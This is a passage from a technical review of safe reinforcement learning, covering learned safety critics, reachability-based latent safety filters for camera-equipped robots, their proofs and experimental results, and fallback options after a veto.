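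The system also looks for actions that score just below the threshold, because these give the most information about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. The critic learns from a small store of recent runs, which gave better estimates of failure in practice.

Unlike this scheme, their implementation draws the next action $a'$ from the *unfiltered* policy when computing the training target. They did this because the critic predicted early in training that most actions were likely to fail, so a filter based on it rejected most of the safe actions too. The critic they tested was therefore trained on data from the filtered policy, but its targets account for some behaviour that the filter would have blocked.

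They also prove that filtering with the critic keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold, even while the agent learns a new task. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right for every state and action it has experienced, and that the pre-training data cover everything the agent will meet on the new task. It also assumes that a safe action always exists, and that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. The coverage assumption excludes unfamiliar situations, where a guarantee would be most useful. The researchers make none of these assumptions in their experiments, and they suggest further study of unfamiliar inputs to the critic.

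### Moving a critic to a harder task

SQRL first trains the critic and a policy together on an easier task, where failures are acceptable. The agent then learns a harder task while the critic checks its actions. Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL in three simulated settings with several earlier methods for safe learning and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained in the same two phases but without a safety critic.

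In the navigation task, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. It could take a narrow bridge between them or a longer way round. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1 per cent.

The second task used a small four-legged robot that learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second during pre-training, then had to learn to walk at 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5 per cent of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. Learning was also steadier with the critic, because the SAC agent without it kept trying new gaits that ended in falls and lost much of its reward each time. In another version of the task, the speed stayed the same but the friction under the feet rose by 25 per cent.

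In the third task, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a cube. Pre-training covered quarter turns, and the new task added another eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC became better at turning it. The critic had learned what was risky for quarter turns and was too cautious about larger turns.

The agent can become less cautious if the critic keeps learning. On the walking task, continuing to train the critic during the second phase gave clearly higher rewards than freezing it. But a critic can only learn that it was too cautious if the agent takes some of the actions the critic scored as risky, and some of those actions may make the agent fall.

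As expected, the agent in the navigation task went round the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and took the bridge when it was 0.2.

These results are good evidence that a critic can transfer to a faster, more slippery or slightly longer version of the same task. They provide little evidence about larger changes, since the body and the kind of failure stayed the same. The reported failure rates exclude failures during pre-training, which ran for between 50,000 and a million steps depending on the task. Those failures do little harm in a simulator but could do serious damage with a real robot.

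### Raising the predicted risk of untried actions

A network trained on the risk equation has no reason to be cautious about actions missing from its data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, added a term to the training loss that raises the predicted risk of such actions. They adapted it from conservative Q-learning, a method that makes an agent underestimate the reward of actions absent from a fixed dataset. For a safety critic the sign is reversed, because the cautious error is to overestimate. The loss is

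$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

The first part raises the scores of actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the data, with a strength set by the weight $\alpha$. The second part trains the critic in the usual way towards the target from the risk equation.

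For a single state considered in isolation, setting the derivative to zero shows where the score ends up:

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of the data from that state in which the agent took action $a$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, an action that the policy now chooses twice as often as it appears in the data gets an extra 0.5. An action that is equally common in both gets no correction. As an action's share of the data approaches zero, the correction grows without limit, but the researchers cap scores at 1.

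The correction can also be negative. If the agent has stopped taking an action because it kept falling, the action is common in the data but rare under the current policy, so its score drops by up to 0.5. The effect is limited because the policy seldom proposes such actions. The correction is never negative when averaged over the actions the policy proposes.

A more serious limit is that both averages use only states already in the data. The extra term makes the critic cautious about new actions in familiar states, but in a state unlike any in the data, the score is still the network's extrapolation.

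### Resampling and the moving threshold

When the critic scores a proposed action above the threshold, the method draws another one from the task policy, up to 100 times. If none is acceptable, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also write that, in practice, the agent takes the lowest-scoring action among the acceptable ones. If the method always draws all 100, the agent takes the lowest-scoring action in both cases, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice.

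The threshold $\epsilon$ changes during training:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V)$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure rate per episode that the designer tolerates, and $\hat V$ is the rate observed in the previous round of training. A higher failure rate in one round therefore lowers the threshold for the next. In the main comparisons the discount was 0.99 and $\chi$ was 0.03, so even after a round without failures the threshold was only 0.0003. Even a certain failure 500 steps away, the length of a whole episode, scores 0.0066, which is well above that threshold. If the previous round's failure rate was above 3 per cent, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. SQRL's settings allowed some actions that were certain to lead to failure seven steps later, whereas these settings are so strict that the agent probably often had to take the least risky action available.

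The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks. Two involved steering a point or a car around traps, two involved pushing a block with a robot arm, and one involved walking on four legs. There was no separate pre-training phase, so all failures during learning counted. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task rewards.

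The most informative comparison was with a method that judged risk by the disagreement among 20 critics instead of using the extra loss term. Both methods eventually came close to zero failures per episode, but the conservative critic got there much earlier. The researchers also tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for $\alpha$ and found almost no difference in performance, which is hard to explain because the overestimate should grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The cap on the scores may explain part of this, and so may the resampling rule, which depends only on the order of the scores when no action passes the threshold.

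Failures still occurred when the tolerated rate was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attributed this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, before it had been trained on enough failures. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. When they gave the system 1,000 hand-labelled steps before training in the car task, failures during learning dropped considerably.

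### What the safety bound amounts to

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \zeta + \chi - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The tolerated rate $\chi$ is the same as before, and $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited number of episodes. The limit on how far one update may change the policy is $\delta$. At each state, the predicted risk changes by some average amount when the new policy chooses the next action instead of the old one, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest such change over all states. The conservative critic overstates the average change by $\Delta$.

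In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 0.01. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, a modest value, the last term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 140 rules nothing out. The only general limit the researchers derive for $\epsilon_C$ is 2, which makes the term about 2,800.

The overestimation term is supposed to offset this. To cancel 140, $\Delta$ must be at least 1.4. But if the critic's scores lie between 0 and 1, the change it predicts can be at most 1, and the true average change can't be lower than −0.1 when $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, so $\Delta$ can't exceed 1.1. This lowers the bound by at most 110, leaving it at 30 or more. With $\epsilon_C = 2$, the researchers' condition requires $\Delta$ to be above 28. They propose meeting it by making $\alpha$ large enough, but no value of $\alpha$ can do this while the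 scores are capped at 1.

Smaller policy updates would reduce the last term, but they would have to be impractically small. Reducing it to 0.01 with the same discount and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ would require a $\delta$ of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, some 200 million times smaller than the value used. Lowering the discount helps far more, because the term is divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. At SQRL's discount of 0.7, the term would be 0.11. However, the inequality behind the proof concerns discounted totals, so at that discount it would provide little information about failures more than a few steps away.

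Under a second theorem, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the amount of experience. Its proof drops the same two terms from a sum and needs the same condition. Both proofs also assume that the agent only takes actions below the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't hold early in training, when the agent may have to take the least risky of 100 unacceptable actions. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, which used four random seeds per task.

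### Why critics tend to underestimate risk

Later work found the opposite bias to the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried to build in. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examined cost critics, which predict the total of future penalties and are closely related to safety critics. It compared their estimates with the true costs, measured by averaging over 1,000 episodes. In two widely used methods that train a policy to stay within a cost limit, the critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several environments.

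A policy trained to reduce predicted risk favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose ten available actions all have a true risk of 0.3, and each estimate is off by 0.1, equally likely to be too high or too low. The lowest of the ten estimates will almost always be 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 should block all ten actions, but the one with the lowest estimate gets through. Choosing the lowest-scoring of 100 actions has the same problem, and the risk equation then passes the underestimate back to earlier actions.

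Their remedy is to store unsafe states the agent has recently visited. A state that resembles several of them gets an additional cost, which raises the critic's estimates near those states. The similarity to a stored state at distance $l$ is $\xi/(l^2 + \xi)$ with $\xi = 0.001$, which is 1 for an identical state and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. To avoid overcorrecting, the method compares its estimates with the costs observed in recent runs and adjusts the weight of the additional cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues report far fewer violations of the cost limit, with task performance comparable to that of their baselines.

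The memory and the conservative loss term cover different cases. The memory raises the critic's risk estimates near known dangers but adds almost nothing in unfamiliar places, so it can't help predict a kind of accident that the agent has never had.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) finds the same underestimation when a critic learns only from recorded data, and explains why it matters more for cost than for reward. An agent can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates if they rank the actions correctly, but the size of a cost estimate also matters because the system compares it with a limit. The paper's method trains several cost critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their disagreement. The paper avoids conservative Q-learning, arguing that it corrects the bias but worsens the policy, and acknowledges that its own method also narrows the range of permitted policies.

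### Horizons without a discount

Some recent critics avoid the discount problem by predicting failure within a fixed period. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* labels each recorded step by whether the robot failed within the next $H$ steps and trains a classifier on those labels. A designer can then read the score as the probability of staying safe for, say, half a second. The labels come from recorded outcomes, so they don't depend on the critic's earlier estimates. Failures later in the period get less weight in training because their link to the current state is less certain.

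The choice of period still matters. A period of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best for a simulated four-legged robot trained on flat ground and tested with stronger pushes and on uneven terrain. Longer periods gave earlier warnings, but at 50 steps the critic was harder to train and so cautious in unfamiliar conditions that the robot earned less reward and sometimes succeeded less often.

The method also stores failures separately and includes a fixed share of them in every round of training. As the policy improves, failures become rare, and a critic trained only on recent experience would gradually lose the ability to recognize them. Saunders and colleagues saw the same kind of forgetting in their Pong agent. Old failures can become outdated, though, because what happened after a given state depended on the policy in use at the time.

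Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, set the horizon by the task instead. Their agent chooses among whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and the critic estimates the probability that the entire manoeuvre will be safe. Hand-written rules supply the probability $p(s,a)$ that each single step is safe. With $o$ for the manoeuvre and $b(s')$ for the probability that it ends in the next state, the critic learns

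$$P(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(s,a)\,\big(b(s') + (1 - b(s'))\,P(s',o)\big)\Big]$$

The probability of the episode ending replaces the discount factor, so a later failure counts as much as an earlier one. If each of five steps is 98 per cent safe, the manoeuvre is about 90 per cent safe. If the fifth step is certain to fail, the whole manoeuvre scores zero.

Each manoeuvre has a fixed way of acting, so the safety that the critic predicts for it does not depend on how the agent chooses among manoeuvres. Experience collected under any earlier policy therefore remains valid for training. If no manoeuvre lasts longer than $N$ steps, repeatedly applying the equation without approximation gives the correct value in at most $N$ rounds.

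The researchers tested the critic in a grid world where a car had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. The critic lowered the chance of choosing an unsafe manoeuvre in proportion to the manoeuvre's estimated risk, without blocking it completely. On the larger map, a critic trained in advance brought violations close to zero. A critic that learned alongside the policy cut them by 87 per cent compared with an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres without protection, and by 83 per cent compared with one that learned under a safety constraint.

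The tests assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so they left out much of the difficulty that motivates learned vetoes. The equation also covers only the period up to the end of a manoeuvre, so a manoeuvre can score as safe even if it ends at a junction where every way to continue is dangerous.

### Scoring the fallback instead of the task policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) calculates the risk of an action by assuming that a cautious fallback policy will take over immediately afterwards. This suits a veto well, because a veto has to decide at each step whether the fallback could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. The score also keeps the same meaning however much the task policy changes during training. In the pit example, the veto would allow the agent to stand still as long as the fallback walks away from the edge.

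Their method, called SOOPER, also keeps track of the cost the agent has already incurred. It allows an action at step $t$ only if

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, Q^{\text{fallback}}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$ and $d$ is the budget for the episode. An agent that has used up most of its budget gets less freedom for the rest of the episode. To compute $Q^{\text{fallback}}$, the system predicts what will follow with a learned model of the environment and adds a penalty wherever that model is uncertain. The penalty applies to unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions, so it covers a case that the conservative loss term leaves open.

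Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every training episode, and they test the method on simulated benchmarks and physical hardware. The budget limits the expected total of discounted costs, so an individual run can still exceed it. The proof requires a safe fallback, dynamics that are smooth to a known degree, and a learned model whose stated margin of error contains the true dynamics for every state and action. In their experiments, they model the dynamics with neural networks. If a network is wrong about an unfamiliar state but its estimated uncertainty is low, the penalty there is too small, and the veto can let the agent continue past the point where the fallback could have saved it.

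## Safety filters learned from images with a world model

SOOPER rates an action by how safe the agent would be if one particular fallback took over afterwards. A more general method checks whether *any* later behaviour could still prevent a failure. Control engineers do this with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a calculation that finds every state from which failure is unavoidable. It normally requires an exact model of the system. Since 2025, researchers have adapted it to robots that observe their surroundings through cameras by running the calculation inside a learned world model.

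### The safety equation

The calculation needs a *margin* $l(s)$, a number that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the system will ever reach from state $s$ if it always takes the safest action. That lowest point comes either now or later, so

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

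where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. If $V(s)$ is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. High values mean safety here, whereas a high score from a safety critic means danger.

This equation is a poor training target because it can have many solutions. Suppose a parked car has a margin of 1 and its safest action is to stay parked. The equation becomes $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which is true for 1 but also for 0.3 or −5. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount:

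$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

The only solution for the parked car is now 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the discounted equation always has exactly one solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The agent standing beside a pit shows how this differs from a probability of failure. Its policy steps into the pit 30 per cent of the time. Let the margin be 1 beside the pit and −1 inside it, with a discount of 0.9 for both measures:

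| Action | Discounted failure probability under the current policy | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.66 | 1 |
| Step into the pit | 0.90 | −0.8 |

A safety critic with a threshold of 0.2 blocks both actions. A veto that blocks actions with negative safety values stops only the step into the pit, because an agent beside the pit can stay out of it forever. The safety value doesn't depend on the task policy, so the same veto can protect several task policies. But the safety value assumes that the system will take the safest action when necessary, so the veto must stay in place and its fallback must be good.

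The discount makes distant failures look harmless, as it does for a safety critic. If the margin stays at 1 until the failure and then drops to −1, a state $k$ steps from certain failure has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With a discount of 0.9, this is positive for any failure seven or more steps away. At 20 steps from the cliff, the fast car that can no longer stop scores 0.76 with a discount of 0.9 and −0.64 with 0.99. A margin that shrinks as the car approaches the edge would lower both scores. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted versions change what the value means.

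### From camera images to a veto

Exact solvers compute the safety value at every point on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables has a million points, and each additional variable multiplies that by 100, so these solvers can't handle camera images. They also need a model of the dynamics, and for many household tasks nobody has a usable one.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the known state, dynamics and failure set with learned versions. They call the result a *latent safety filter*. It takes five steps to build and use:

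1. **Encode the images.** A neural network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$.
2. **Learn a world model.** A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. It trains on recorded behaviour of any quality, including random movements and failures.
3. **Train a failure classifier.** People label frames in which a failure is visible, and a small network learns a margin $l(z)$ from the labels.
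4. **Solve the safety equation in imagination.** Reinforcement learning trains a value function and a fallback on runs that the world model generates, so the robot causes no further accidents.
5. **Filter the task policy.** At each step, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback acts.

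The classifier in the third step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \delta - l(z)\} + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max\{0,\ \delta + l(z)\}$$

This loss is zero when every safe frame has a margin of at least $\delta$ and every failed frame has a margin of at most $-\delta$. Without the positive constant $\delta$, the network could reach zero loss by outputting zero for every frame.

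In the fourth step, every imagined run starts from a real image, because an arbitrary list of numbers might not correspond to anything in the world model's training data. In one experiment, the researchers also stopped each run after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from that data.

As with a safety critic, people only have to recognise a failure that has already happened, and the safety equation works backwards from it. In a simulated task with toy blocks, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip. The classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen over.

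The world model can also include chance, and the equation then averages the values of the possible next states. This can hide rare disasters. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a state with a value of −1 and otherwise leads to a state with a value of 1, the average is 0.8, so the filter allows the action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy mention that the filter could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes.

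### Tests on a car, toy blocks and a bag of sweets

The first experiment used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so the researchers could calculate the true safety values on a grid. The latent filter, which used images and the car's heading, missed about 1.4 per cent of the states in which a crash was unavoidable and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the safe ones. A filter trained with the exact state and dynamics missed 5 per cent and wrongly flagged 1 per cent.

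The researchers tested the fallbacks separately, starting from 250 states in which a perfect driver could still avoid the obstacle. The latent filter's fallback succeeded from 240 of them and the other filter's from 246. The latent filter was better at recognising unavoidable crashes but slightly worse at preventing avoidable ones.

One filter used a world model trained on data without any right turns. It treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash, which led to false blocks. Leaving a kind of failure out of the data is more dangerous, because a filter can only protect against outcomes that its world model can predict. Like a safety critic, the filter therefore needs some failures in its training data.

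In the block task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The researchers compared their filter with an SQRL safety critic that used the same world model and failure classifier. Each row of the table gives the results of 50 runs:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
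| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The critic learned from a policy that minimised risk, so a reckless task policy can't explain its poor results. The latent filter's clearest advantage is that the robot still finished the task. It was only slightly safer than the stricter critic, with 10 failures compared with 11. The researchers report only one threshold for their filter in this comparison, so it isn't clear how sensitive the filter is to that choice.

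In the final experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. One task policy, which had learned from people lifting a sealed bag by the wrong end, spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. A well-trained task policy spilled one Skittle in its whole series of runs, both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

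The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, neither of which was in its training data. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer M&M's bag. The researchers suggest that the image encoder represented these bags as similar to the one used in training, but the world model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

### Values that fall too abruptly

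When a latent filter intervenes, the fallback takes full control. This can prevent a spill and also prevent the robot from ever lifting the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, tried to correct the proposed action instead of replacing it. Their method, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\big)$$

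Here $Q(z,a)$ is the safety value of taking action $a$ in latent state $z$, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback's action, and $\epsilon$ is a small buffer. With $\alpha = 0.85$, an action may reduce the available safety above the buffer by at most 15 per cent.

The correction works only if the value declines gradually as danger approaches. A failure classifier tends to give nearly the same high margin to all safe frames and nearly the same low margin to all failed ones. If the margin is always either 1 or −1, every state from which the robot can stay safe has a value of 1, even if the robot is about to lose its last chance to escape. Until then, all the candidate actions look equally safe.

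Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore prove that the steepness of the value function is limited by the steepness of the margin:

$$L_V \le L_l \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

$L_V$ and $L_l$ are the steepest slopes of the value and the margin. $L_f$ is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two similar states. The proof requires $\gamma L_f < 1$. With the researchers' discount of 0.995, $L_f$ must be below about 1.005, so each step must barely increase the distance between similar states. Contact between objects easily breaks this condition, because a small difference in a push can decide whether a block falls. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in a latent space. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on $L_V$. It shows that a smooth margin can be enough for a smooth value function, but evidence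 that a smooth margin helps has to come from experiments.

A penalty that keeps the margin's slope near a chosen value between safe and failed examples makes the margin smoother and needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, the largest change in the margin from one step to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17 with the penalty, while the classifier remained about as accurate.

A second problem was that the value function had learned mainly from the fallback's behaviour. A cautious fallback may never grasp the bag, which leaves little data about the actions the task policy proposes. The researchers therefore let the task policy generate half of the imagined runs, and in those runs the training target uses the task policy's next action instead of the safest one. The resulting value no longer depends purely on the best possible behaviour, so it can be too pessimistic when the task policy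 is careless.

On the real robot, they tested each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Full switch to the fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Correction without the smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The full switch eliminated spills but didn't increase the number of successful lifts. The smooth margin allowed lifts to succeed rather than stall. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting movement, the version trained without data from the task policy moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials.

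The headline figure overstates LatentCBF's advantage in simulation. LatentCBF's corrections were 45 per cent smaller on average than those of a full switch with the same smooth margin, but smoothing had increased the full switch's average from 1.5 to 2.0. Compared with a correcting filter without the smooth margin, LatentCBF reduced the average only from 1.3 to 1.1.

In use, control passes back and forth between the two policies, which even a mixture of them does not reproduce. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) therefore trains the value function on data collected while the filter is running.

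### Choosing the image encoder

Every later part of a latent filter depends on the information the encoder keeps. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses this limit to measure how cautious a filter must be.

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five ready-made encoders with encoders trained for the task. They tested filters built on them in simulation, on a humanoid robot placing an apple in a bowl, a car avoiding two obstacles, and a vehicle crossing an area with hazards. Some filters kept the encoder fixed, while others adjusted it during safety training. Adjusting it reduced violations, counted as time steps spent in a failed state, in 16 of 18 comparisons.

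When the encoder was frozen and the filter relied on the value function alone, 6 of 18 filters led to more violations than the unfiltered task policy. With adjusted encoders, 2 of 18 did. Adjustment also had a drawback in the hazard task. The best filter there reduced violations from 61 to 19 per run, but the vehicle reached its goal in only 24 per cent of runs, whereas the unfiltered vehicle always reached it.

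A good failure classifier didn't guarantee a good filter either, since a filter also has to learn which states lead to failure. In the humanoid task, the adjusted encoder whose classifier matched the failure labels least well produced the filter with the fewest violations, 0.42 per run. That encoder was a version of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, that summarises the image in one vector. A version that describes each patch of the image separately had a better classifier but 4.62 violations per run. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the patch-based version's latent state was too large for reinforcement learning to solve the safety equation well.

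An encoder that recognises danger well can still be a poor basis for predicting the future. In the humanoid task, a filter using R3M, an encoder trained on first-person video, led to 1.88 violations per run when the value function rated the action directly, but 8.14 when the world model first predicted the next state. With the patch-based version of DINOv2, prediction reduced violations from 3.52 to 1.86. A builder therefore has to test the complete filter, because the accuracy of one component is weak evidence of how well the whole will work.

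Better encoding can't recover information that the camera never captured. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A filter using an ordinary colour camera failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera never failed.

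Standard accuracy figures can hide this problem. A simple classifier using only the colour images labelled 87 per cent of the frames correctly, but those images removed only about 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 per cent for infrared images. Kim and colleagues found that training with infrared images made a filter that ran on colour images alone safer, but also more cautious.

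### Giving the filter a new constraint as an image

A latent filter learns one definition of failure, and a new definition normally requires a new classifier and value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, instead let the user show the robot an image of what it should avoid. For example, a robot sweeping a table receives a picture of objects lying in a forbidden area. The margin is then the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and the one that represents the picture:

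$$l(z;\, z_c) = -\,\text{sim}\big(E(z),\, E(z_c)\big)$$

Here $z_c$ represents the constraint image, and $E$ is a small network trained to keep the features that matter for the constraint, since the similarity might otherwise reflect irrelevant ones. During training, the system treats random images from its dataset as constraints, so one value function learns to handle many definitions of failure.

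Agrawal and colleagues tried 50 constraint images in a simulated driving test. The fallback kept the car safe in 92.4 per cent of the starting states from which safety was possible, compared with 90.8 per cent for a filter built for one fixed obstacle. Without the network $E$, the figure was 83.6 per cent. When the filter received only the output of $E$ instead of the full latent states, the figure fell to 50.4 per cent, because $E$ had kept the car's position but discarded its heading, which is needed to avoid a failure but not to measure similarity to one.

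On a real robot, the filter recognised a forbidden area between two areas for which the researchers had built separate filters. Neither of those separate filters treated the area in between as unsafe.

The user's examples also determine how similar a state must be to the picture to count as a failure. The researchers choose a threshold that recognises at least a set share of matching examples, 90 per cent in the robot experiment. This guarantee applies to the similarity measure, but the filter uses the same threshold on the learned value function, assuming that the function's errors are small. AnySafe also needs labels showing how similar different situations are, and it can only adapt to images like those in the world model's training data. More recently, *CrossSafe* (2026) extends latent filters to different robot bodies, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*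 (2026) extends them to written instructions.

### The guarantees that learning removes

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that, in the exact theory, a system that starts in a state where failure is avoidable and follows the safest policy will never fail. A filter based on the exact value, like a shield with an accurate model, has no misses and no false blocks.

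A latent filter does not guarantee safety. The failure classifier can miss a failure that nobody labelled, and the safety equation then can't identify the earlier states that lead to it. The value function is an approximation learned from short imagined runs, and the fallback may not find the safest action even when one exists. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy point out that even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the data used to train the world model and classifier. The discounted equation has a single solution, but that solution describes the learned world, which may differ from the real one.

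*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested safety filters on a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area missing from the world model's training data. The world model predicted that the car would travel less far at each step than it did, so the value function overestimated how much time was left to steer away. An ordinary latent filter failed to prevent a collision, and so did UNISafe, a filter designed to treat unfamiliar predictions as unsafe. UNISafe measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several predictors, but in the slippery area most of them made similar wrong predictions.

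Cao and Bansal address this by comparing each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next image. When recent errors are larger, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest value among them. In the slippery area, this made the filter intervene early enough to avoid the obstacle. The method has a guarantee about how often prediction errors will exceed the allowed range, but not about how often the car will crash. The filter can also respond only after it observes an error, which is too late if the first wrong prediction already makes a failure unavoidable.

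Builders also set the threshold above zero to allow for values that are slightly too high, but this only helps if the error is smaller than the threshold. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used 0.4 for the blocks and 0.3 for the Skittles. They could measure the error for the simulated car by comparing with the true values on the grid, but the Skittles task has no true values to compare with.

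## Choosing what happens after a veto

A veto only rules out one action. The machine may still be moving or holding something, so it needs another command at once. The main fallbacks have different requirements and fail in different situations:

| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed action | An action that is harmless in every state | The right response depends on the situation |
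| Another action from the task policy | A task policy that sometimes proposes something safe | All its likely actions are dangerous |
| The nearest permitted action | A danger score that is accurate close to the threshold | The score is slightly wrong, or a small correction isn't enough |
| A learned recovery policy | Examples of danger and of ways out of it | The state is unfamiliar, or the policy takes over too late |
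| A return to the start | A task that the agent can undo | The agent has already done something irreversible |
| Stopping | Enough time and space to stop | Stopping, or standing still, is itself dangerous |
| A call to a person | Someone who is free to take over | The machine can't wait |

### Replacing a single action

A fixed action works in a game like Pong, where Saunders and colleagues could always replace a blocked action with "up" because moving away from the forbidden zone does no harm. A robot arm has no equivalent command, since moving up keeps it from hitting a table below but could drive it into a shelf above.

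Drawing another action from the task policy works best while that policy still tries a wide range of actions. Training usually narrows the range. Suppose a trained driving policy draws its steering command from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and only commands below 0.5 avoid an obstacle. Safe commands are then at least eight standard deviations below the mean, so all 100 draws that Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow would almost certainly be dangerous.

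The nearest permitted action tends to lie on the boundary of what the veto allows, so it may be unsafe if the danger score is even slightly wrong. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with benchmark tests, compares three ways of keeping an agent within a verified set of safe actions. The system can replace an unsafe action, move it to the nearest safe one, or remove all unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement performed best. The survey suggests that future methods should aim for a point some distance inside the safe set. That distance matters even more for a learned veto, because its boundary may be in the wrong place.

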